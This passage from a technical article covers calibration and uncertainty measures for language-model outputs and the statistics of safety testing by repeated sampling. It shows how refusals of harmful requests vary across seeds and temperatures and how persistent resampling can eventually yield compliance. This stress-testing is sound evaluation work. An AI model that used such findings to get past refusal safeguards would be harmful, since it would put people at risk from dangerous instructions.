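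This is zero for a calibrated ensemble, but also whenever the two differences cancel. With $\sigma_x^2=2$, $\sigma_y^2=1$, $c_{xx}=1.2$ and $c_{xy}=0.7$, the ratio is exactly 1 even though each member has twice the variance of the real weather. Dirkson and Buehner simulated exaggerated forecasts that passed the comparison of spread with error for this reason. They propose checking the mean, the variance and the correlations separately. For a model that estimates salaries, an evaluator could check whether the estimates vary as much from job to job as real salaries do, and whether samples correlate with each other more than with the real salaries.

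The ratio also describes an average over many cases and gives little information about any one of them. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error. If a perfect ensemble has a spread of 1°C on half of days and 3°C on the other half, with normally distributed errors, the correlation between its spread and the size of its error is only about 0.5, because a forecast with a large spread can still be nearly right. If the spread were the same every day, there would be no correlation. Whitaker and Loughe expect spread to be most useful as a predictor when it is unusually large or small.

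### Measuring spread in text

The spread-skill ratio uses the ensemble mean, but sentences can't be averaged. An evaluator can calculate spread without a mean, because the sample variance equals half the average squared difference between pairs of members. In a calibrated ensemble, the average squared difference between a member and the observation is $2\sigma^2$, the same as between two members. Comparing these two averages requires no correction for ensemble size. To apply the comparison to text, an evaluator only needs a measure of how similar two texts are.

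Such a measure is called a kernel, written $k(x,y)$. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, define the kernel score of a forecast distribution $P$ as

$$S_k(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,y)$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$. Lower is better. Samples that resemble the observation improve the score, and samples that resemble each other worsen it, so repeating one answer pays off only if that answer is close to the truth.

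| Kernel | Type of outcome | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if $x$ and $y$ are the same, otherwise 0 | Categories | Brier score minus 1 |
| $-\lvert x-y\rvert$ | Single numbers | Twice the CRPS |
| $-\lVert x-y\rVert$ | Lists of numbers | Twice the energy score |

For categories with forecast probabilities $p_a$ and correct answer $c$, the first kernel gives $\sum_a p_a^2-2p_c$. Adding 1 turns this into $\sum_a(p_a-o_a)^2$, where $o_a$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. This is the Brier score in its original form, which sums over all categories. The second kernel gives $2\,\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, or twice the CRPS. (Strictly, Gruber and Buettner's definition requires a positive semidefinite kernel. Adding $|x|+|y|$ to the second kernel satisfies this and changes the score only by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast.)

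The energy score replaces the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two points:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

If two ensemble members put a storm at map positions (0, 0) and (6, 8) and it arrives at (3, 4), each forecast is off by 5 units. The mean distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is also 5. The score is the mean error minus half the mean distance between members, which is 2.5. If both members had put the storm at (0, 0), the distance between them would have been zero and the score would have been 5.

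Kernel scores are proper. If the observation $Y$ comes from a distribution $Q$, the expected score is

$$\big[\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')\big]-\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')$$

The part in brackets is a squared distance between $P$ and $Q$, called the maximum mean discrepancy. It is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is right. The forecaster can't influence the last term. Gruber (2025) explains in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* that estimating the discrepancy itself requires several draws from the true distribution. The kernel score needs only one, so it suits questions with a single reference answer.

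To compare text answers, software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. A kernel such as $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$ then measures how close two embeddings are. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" might get a similarity of 0.8, so nobody has to decide whether they are the same answer. However, the similarity depends on the embedding model, and two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may get a high score.

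Kernel entropy is the average similarity between samples with a minus sign in front, $-\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')$. Three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a kernel entropy of −0.8. It is the counterpart of ensemble spread for text, and it needs neither the correct answer nor access to the model's internals. (Kernel language entropy, which *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes, is a different measure that also uses the similarities between answers.)

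### The agreement check

Comparing spread with error is simple when answers can only be the same or different. If the correct answer behaves like another sample, two samples should agree with each other as often as one sample agrees with the correct answer, and that rate is a single sample's accuracy.

Consider a large set of questions on which a model gives one answer in 70% of samples, a second in 20% and a third in 10%. Two samples agree with probability $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$. If the model is calibrated, the first answer is correct on 70% of the questions, the second on 20% and the third on 10%, so a random sample is also right 54% of the time. If the three answers are instead correct on 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, accuracy falls to

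$$0.7\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.2=0.43$$

Agreement then exceeds accuracy by 11 percentage points, which indicates overconfidence. Like the spread-skill ratio, this check applies to averages over many questions. An evaluator still has to decide which answers count as the same. Two samples per question are enough for an unbiased estimate of agreement, but the share of samples giving the most common answer tends to be too high in small ensembles.

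Ding's published averages alone show that GPT-4.1 fails the check on the GPQA science questions. The most common answer made up 89% of samples on average, so two samples agreed at least 79% of the time ($0.89^2$). The most common answer was right in 48% of cases. Even if all the remaining samples had been correct, they would have added only 11 points, so a single sample was right at most 59% of the time. Agreement was therefore at least 20 points higher than accuracy.

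Passing the check is weaker evidence, because opposite faults can cancel here too, as the two hypothetical models with 90% accuracy show. Model A always fails the same 10 prompts out of 100. If it also gives the same wrong answer each time, its samples agree 100% of the time, so it is overconfident. Model B fails each prompt with probability 0.1. If its wrong answers are all different, two of its samples agree 81% of the time, so it is underconfident. A model that behaved like A on half of its prompts and like B on the other half would have 90.5% agreement and 90% accuracy, which looks almost perfect.

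### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The same idea appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of neural networks on separate datasets and found that the two networks disagreed on new images about as often as each was wrong. These two rates need not match. If each network is wrong on 10% of images, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0%, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if they never err on the same image.

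Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the result roughly holds when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting values or the order of the training images. They had expected these networks to disagree much less. On standard sets of photographs and house numbers, the error rate was mostly between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. An engineer could therefore estimate a classifier's accuracy without labeled test images by training it twice and measuring how often the two versions disagree on unlabeled ones.

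Jiang and colleagues also proved that expected disagreement equals expected error if the ensemble of possible networks is calibrated across all its answers together. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that this follows almost directly from the definitions. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's probabilities predict, and this kind of calibration means that the prediction is right on average. In one of their examples of a miscalibrated model, class A is correct 70% of the time but the model chooses it with probability 20%. Two draws from the model agree 68% of the time ($0.2^2+0.8^2$), while a single draw is right only 38% of the time.

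Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular. Disagreement gives the accuracy on new data only if the ensemble is calibrated on that data, and checking calibration requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the criticism. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles were less calibrated on the images where their members disagreed more, even when the images resembled the training data, which weakens the assumption that calibration carries over from old data to new.

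Both the theorem and the objection apply to samples from a single language model, because the proof requires only that predictions come from some distribution. So we can't use agreement among a model's answers to establish its accuracy on new questions. On questions with known answers, the gap between agreement and accuracy is still an easily computed measure of overconfidence.

### Tests on question answering

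Gruber and Buettner tested whether kernel entropy could pick out wrong answers. They used OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, in every size except the 30-billion-parameter version. The questions came from CoQA, which asks about a given passage (7,983 questions), and from TriviaQA (17,943). They compared kernel entropy with five other measures:

- predictive entropy, calculated from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens
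- the same entropy adjusted for the length of the answer
- semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning before calculating the entropy
- lexical similarity, the average overlap in wording between samples
- p(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct

The score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Kernel entropy had the best AUROC for almost every model size and both datasets. A version that compared the texts without embeddings did worse but still clearly beat lexical similarity.

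An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by a formula called ROUGE-L, was above 0.3:

$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}(s,t)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(s,t)}{\mathrm{length}(s)+\mathrm{length}(t)}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. By this formula, "not in 1969" scores 0.8 against the reference "in 1969" and so counts as correct. Earlier researchers had reported that the rule matched human judgment for 89% of CoQA answers and 96% of TriviaQA answers. But the choice of threshold can change which measure wins. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied it for GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to TriviaQA. A measure based on the probability of the whole answer looked worse than the alternatives at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. Kernel entropy's lead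 might therefore depend partly on the threshold of 0.3.

The OPT models are also base models, while most current models have had further training, which tends to make their samples agree too much. Published tests of kernel entropy on recent models are hard to find, but there are tests of simple agreement. In Ding's data on the GPT-4.1 family, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was weakest for the full GPT-4.1 model, at 0.20 on GPQA and 0.31 on the AIME mathematics problems.

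Althoubi tested whether confidence signals could improve a vote among eight samples, using seven methods that gave more weight to samples that looked more reliable. Across eight models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families and five sets of questions, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple testing. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning switched off but a sign of error with it switched on.

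### Ranking errors and estimating their size

AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it. Huang and colleagues' rank-calibration method also depends only on order, since it requires only that answers with higher uncertainty be worse on average. Both can therefore be used to compare uncertainty measures with different scales. A ranking is enough to choose which 100 answers a person should review, but not to decide whether the remaining answers are safe to use unchecked.

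Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, show how much the two qualities can differ in river forecasts. They trained ten neural networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks had the same design and training data, from 1980 to 2005, but started from different random values and received the data in different orders. Gallant and Wilson tested them on 2013 to 2022 and divided the error by the corrected spread, which is the inverse of the spread-skill ratio. A calibrated ensemble scores 1, and higher values mean too little spread.

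| Days | Error divided by corrected spread |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of predicted flows | 2.1 |
| Highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.3 |
| Highest tenth of observed flows | 5.8 |
| Observed flows above the 1980–2005 record | 17.9 |

The last two rows overstate the problem because their days were chosen for extreme outcomes, many of which the ensemble underpredicted. Extreme flows are also hard to measure, and the networks predict only an average flow, so their spread leaves out natural variability. But these ratios compare typical errors after subtracting each group's average bias, and the days in the first two rows were chosen by prediction alone. The spread was also far too small on those days, and the shortfall grew with the flow.

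The spread nevertheless ranked days by error very well. When Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of days with the largest spread, the root mean squared error of the rest fell by 71%. Removing the 10% with the largest actual errors would have cut it by 86%, and removing days at random made no difference. Much of this success came from errors being larger when rivers are high. Removing the days with the highest predicted flow, without using the spread, cut the error by 65%.

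Multiplying the spread by a constant would not make it match the size of the error, because error grew roughly as the spread to the power of 1.3. When the spread doubled, the error rose by a factor of about 2.5, so a multiplier that suited ordinary days would be too small for floods. The catchments where the spread ranked errors best tended, if anything, to have slightly worse underdispersion.

Evaluators of language models would need to run the same two tests. The first checks whether answers with 90% agreement or more are wrong less often than answers with 60% agreement. If they are, the ranking works. The second measures how often the answers with 90% agreement or more are wrong.

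### Repeating the same mistake

Gallant and Wilson explain the missing spread by splitting each network's error into two parts:

$$\varepsilon_m=b+\delta_m$$

Each network's error has a part $b$ that all the networks share, for example because they all received the same wrong rainfall figures, and a part $\delta_m$ that differs between networks. Subtracting one forecast from another cancels $b$, so the spread depends only on $\delta_m$. If a language model's estimates of a salary are all about $60,000, with a spread of $1,000, and the true figure is $80,000, the error is 20 times the spread. Drawing more samples makes the average more precise, but it stays near $60,000.

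For answers that are right or wrong, let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct and $C$ the chance that two wrong samples match. Two samples then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)+(1-p)^2(1-C)$$

When a model always gives the same wrong answer, $p=0$ and $C=1$, so disagreement is zero even though the error rate is 100%. Reasoning raises $C$, for example from 61–65% to 74–77% in Althoubi's tests of Qwen3 on GPQA.

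Such errors are common in some models. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 found that at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. For the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, the figure was 9%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed preference for certain wrong answers could explain such agreement. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some runs, simulated independent votes, and compared the results with a held-out run. For five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The remaining agreement probably reflects differences between runs, since each GPT-4.1 participant wrote their own prompts. Letting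 the simulated preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the remaining agreement.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of the errors that they repeat consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow from the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples and the samples agree on these errors. Detectors trained on the models' internal states don't depend on such disagreement, but they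 also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they still reached 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

Gruber and Buettner found similar failures outside text. For a speech generator, kernel entropy had a strong negative correlation with error. The generator's outputs varied least on the sentences it handled worst, so low kernel entropy was a sign of error. In another experiment, they trained image generators on handwritten digits, but only about 1% of the examples were zeros. As training continued, the generators got worse at drawing zeros while the variation between separately trained generators kept shrinking. Training the model again with different data would not have exposed the problem, because all the generators had seen too few zeros.

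A second model may not share the first model's self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal states to their detectors, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. But models' errors are far from independent. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. That figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it doesn't contradict the 9.6%, but it does mean that two models can agree on a wrong answer.

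## Refusals that change when a prompt is repeated

Safety tests usually send a model each harmful request once and report the share of responses that break the rules. That average does not show how often any particular prompt fails. A 10% failure rate could come from a model that always fails on the same 10 prompts out of 100, or from one that fails on each prompt 10% of the time.

### Variation within and between prompts

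Code each result as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the failure probability of prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ the average over all prompts. The variance of a single result on a randomly chosen prompt then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

Variance within prompts comes from results that change when a prompt is repeated, and variance between prompts comes from some prompts being riskier than others. Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.09, but it is all between prompts for A, where every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and all within prompts for B, where every $p_i$ is 0.1.

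The within-prompt part is also the lowest Brier score that an evaluator can expect when forecasting single results.

One sample per prompt can't distinguish the two models, however many prompts the evaluator tries, because each model fails on a randomly chosen prompt with probability 10%. Two samples per prompt are enough, because their outcomes differ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability of failing on prompt $i$. Half the disagreement rate across prompts therefore estimates the average within-prompt variance.

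The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share of the variance. It is 1 for A and 0 for B. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it on programming problems, where software checks each answer. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, mostly at temperature 0.3, and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Those models were closer to A than to B, although a higher temperature would probably have moved them towards B.

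### The beta-binomial model

With only a few repeats, the raw failure rates exaggerate the differences between prompts. A prompt with a 10% failure probability will usually show a rate of 0% or 20% in five samples. The beta-binomial model allows for this noise. It treats each prompt's failure probability as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The chance of $s$ failures in $b$ samples is then

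$$\Pr(s\mid b)=\binom{b}{s}\frac{\mathrm{Be}(s+\alpha,\;b-s+\beta)}{\mathrm{Be}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $\mathrm{Be}$ is the beta function. Software finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. The average failure probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the intraclass correlation is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. When $b=1$, the formula depends only on the average, so single samples again reveal nothing about how the prompts differ.

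The fitted model gives the chance that a random prompt survives $k$ repeats without a failure:

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

It also gives an estimated failure rate of $(\alpha+s)/(\alpha+\beta+b)$ for a prompt that has failed $s$ times in $b$ samples. All four cases below have an average failure rate of 10%.

| Distribution of failure probabilities | Intraclass correlation | Prompts with a failure in ten repeats | Estimated failure probability after five clean repeats |
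|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$ | 0.50 | 26% | 1.7% |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=9$ | 0.09 | 53% | 6.7% |
| Model B | 0 | 65% | 10% |

Five clean repeats are therefore good evidence of safety for a model like A but no evidence for B. The evaluator uses results on the other prompts to judge how strong this evidence is.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used the beta-binomial model to predict how many prompts would produce a given event, such as a successful attack or a solved problem, at least once in many attempts. They checked the predictions against 10,000 samples per prompt. The beta-binomial model did at least as well as the earlier methods in all their comparisons. One of those methods fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, which fails when the early results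 don't follow the long-run trend.

The beta distribution is still an assumption. It implies that every prompt will fail eventually, so it can't represent a completely safe prompt. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the fit is sensitive when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are far below 1, which happens when most prompts nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

Evaluators can add levels to the model for more complicated data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for data with repeats nested within prompts and prompts within subject areas. The estimate for a prompt with few samples then also uses data from similar prompts.

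### The same request under 20 settings

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how often refusals change, using 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests had no added text meant to get around the models' safety training. Each request went to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

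Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across a model's 20 samples. Requests also changed labels when only the seed varied:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Some of these changes are mild, such as a refusal in one sample and a hedged, partial answer in another. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed across the 20 samples fell from 25% to 11%. Some changes also come from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical text differently.

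The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 samples had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. An average over all 876 requests would hide this difference between subjects.

Larsen tested how reliable a single sample is by comparing random samples from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label. One sample matched the majority of all 20 samples 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% of the time and ten 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the majority came from only five samples, one sample matched it 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

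The 92.5% agreement is the average share of the most common label, because a randomly chosen sample matches its set's majority label that often. It therefore has the same upward bias as the share of the most common answer when a trivia question is sampled repeatedly. Agreement is also guaranteed to reach 100% when the test uses every sample in the reference set. The samples also mix all four temperatures, whereas most users encounter only one.

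### Why a majority of refusals is not enough

A bigger problem is treating the majority label as correct. A model might refuse a request for instructions to make a weapon in 90% of samples and comply in the other 10%. The majority label is "refuse", so the samples in which it complies count as errors. But if 10,000 people send the request, about 1,000 will get the instructions.

Taking more samples makes the majority label more misleading here. With three samples, most responses are refusals 97% of the time. With 100 samples, a majority of refusals is practically certain, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a label that leaves out the danger.

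Calling a prompt unsafe after any failure avoids this, but makes the label depend on the number of repeats. The same prompt would be labeled unsafe in 10% of tests with one sample and in 65% of tests with ten. An estimated failure probability, reported with the number of samples, avoids both problems. The majority label is the right reference only if the deployed system uses a majority vote, for example by generating several responses and refusing when most of them refuse.

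Larsen also looked at the risk from persistent users. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced at least one full compliance in 20 samples. For these, the median expected number of attempts to get a compliance was two. If attempts are independent, the expected number is one divided by the compliance rate, so half of these combinations complied at least half the time. The median therefore mostly describes requests that the models often answered anyway. It also leaves out requests with a small chance of compliance that happened to produce none in 20 samples, which would occur 82% of the time if the chance were 1%.

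### One hundred samples per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used far more repeats on fewer prompts. It took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B with 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. For comparison, it ran a conventional test with three samples per prompt at temperature 0.

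In the conventional test, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 is perfect. With 100 samples per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that two models with nearly the same benchmark score can carry quite different risks.

The difference between the models may well be real, but the extra samples can't have revealed it. Taking three samples per prompt gives the same expected failure rate as taking 100 if the prompts, temperature and scoring rule are the same. Here the scoring rules differed. The conventional test scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1, while the repeated test counted any response that wasn't both safe and coherent as a failure. Even if each of Gemma's failures had scored 0.5, a 19.5% failure rate would have given an average score of about 0.90.

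The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failures at temperature 0 | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is unhelpful but rarely dangerous. Its overall failure rate fell to about 3% at temperature 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. An evaluator therefore can't assume that temperature 0 is the safest setting by a given measure.

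The repeats did add information about individual prompts. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the repeated test, and failures appeared in many more risk categories. The stricter scoring rule explains some of this. But even under the same rule, more prompts would fail at least once in the repeated test, because each prompt has more chances to fail.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

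In a second study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026), Broadwater and Broadwater used one definition of failure throughout, so the effect of repetition is clearer. They sent 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to two models at temperature 0.2, drawing five samples per prompt and then 150 more in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, 5 samples | 7.50% | 0.63% |
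| Average failure rate, 150 samples | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

The average barely changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures after five samples from Qwen, 790 failed at least once in the longer run. Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, since it labeled 150 responses to each prompt and could have mislabeled any of them.

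These figures also allow a rough check of the beta-binomial model. A beta distribution that matches Qwen's average failure rate and its 771 failing prompts after five samples has $\alpha\approx 0.04$ and $\beta\approx 0.55$. It predicts about 1,460 failing prompts after 150 samples, close to the actual 1,554. The same calculation for Gemma, which had only 84 failing prompts after five samples, predicts about 210, well short of the actual 290.

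Sending all 5,694 prompts 150 times takes more than 850,000 samples per model, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which clean prompts were most worth repeating. They trained a standard machine learning classifier on the five-sample results, using each prompt's embedding and simple features of its text, such as length and vocabulary. The classifier scored only prompts from groups it had not trained on. Repeating the top-ranked 10% of clean prompts would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random selection of the same size.

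For Qwen, a much simpler rule worked nearly as well as the classifier. It ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and it found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier. An evaluator can therefore get much of the benefit by testing prompts similar to known failures. With both methods, most hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The failure rate among the chosen prompts also doesn't estimate the average for the whole set, because the evaluator chose them for being risky.

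Kazdan and colleagues allocate repeats by results alone. If the goal is to predict how many prompts will fail within $k$ attempts, they show that, for a simple estimator and a large number of prompts, the best number of samples for a prompt is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)^{2k-1}}$$

This is largest at $p_i=1/(2k)$. For 100 attempts, the prompts most worth repeating are those that fail about once in 200 samples. A prompt that fails about half the time needs few repeats, because it will almost certainly fail within 100 attempts whether its probability is 40% or 60%. Nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so their method keeps sampling the prompts that have produced the event least often. In simulations, it beat equal allocation by a wide margin when a few prompts were much harder than the rest. On real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of this rule from that of the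 beta-binomial model.

### When repeats are not independent

All of these estimates assume that repeats of a prompt are independent and that its failure probability stays fixed. A supplier could break the assumption by updating the model during the test or by returning a stored response. Even a weak connection between repeats matters when there are many of them. If the results of $R$ repeats have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the variance of their average is higher than for independent repeats by a factor of

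$$1+(R-1)r$$

With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 6, so the 100 repeats carry as much information as 17 independent ones.

Broadwater treats independence as an approximation and accepts that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports a check that every combination of model, prompt and temperature had 100 separate samples. This guards against counting a stored response many times, but a common cause can still affect separate samples. A stronger test would spread the repeats over several days and compare the daily failure rates.

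At temperature 0, most of the variation comes from how the server groups requests, so repeats might all match on a quiet server but differ during a busy hour. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when whole runs were repeated without random sampling, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of individual verdicts changed, but the changes nearly canceled out in the summary scores, so a stable average is weak evidence that the same prompts are failing each time.

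Real users' attempts aren't always independent either. Someone who tries again in the same conversation sends a different prompt, because the model also receives its earlier refusal. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt their wording to previous responses. A failure probability estimated from identical repeats can be far too low for these attackers.

### More prompts or more repeats

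With $N$ prompts and $R$ repeats of each, the variance of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. Repeats reduce only the second term, while new prompts reduce both. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 samples. For model A, using 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and using 100 prompts ten times each gives 3 points. For model B, both plans give 0.9 points. If new prompts are free, repeating old ones never makes the average more precise.

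The gain from repetition also has a limit. For the median model that Zhou and colleagues tested, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Repeats make more sense when good prompts are expensive to write and check. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and a sample costs $c_g$, the best number of repeats is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

On their programming problems, five repeats would be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as 88 samples.

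Results also vary with the wording of a prompt, and testing alternative wordings uses model calls that could otherwise go to repeating the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the overall estimate. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added items first and then alternative wordings.

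Evaluators still need some repeats to find out how precise their average is for a fixed set of prompts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, suggest running every task once and a random subset twice. They tested this on 880 programming tasks with five recorded runs each. To estimate the average of all 4,400 results, they used one result from every task and a second from 220 of them, or 1,100 in total. If few of the repeated pairs disagree, the unseen runs probably agree too, and the confidence interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 results chosen at random, by a median of 31%.

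Repeats are also more useful when comparing two models on the same prompts. Both models tend to find the same prompts difficult, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's results from the other's. The remaining variation is mostly within prompts, and repetition reduces it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports this pattern on most of the benchmarks studied. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if the evaluator runs each problem once and ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeats lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

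Testing new prompts usually finds more failing prompts than spending the same number of samples on repeats. In the AIR-BENCH data for Qwen 2.5 7B, the average failure rate implies that one sample per prompt would find about 75 failing prompts per 1,000 samples. Five samples per prompt found 27 per 1,000, and 150 samples per prompt found about 2. But an evaluator who needs to know whether a model will give out instructions for one particular weapon can't replace that request with one that is easier to test. For such prompts, the evaluator has to repeat the request to measure how often the model's refusal fails.

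## Rare harmful outputs and forecasts of their frequency

An evaluator can measure how likely a model is to fail on a dangerous request by repeating the request, but only if some of the samples fail. If none of 500 samples fails, the true probability of failure may still be above zero. The evaluator can then calculate how high it could plausibly be, and can try to forecast how often failures will occur once millions of people use the model.

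### What zero failures establish

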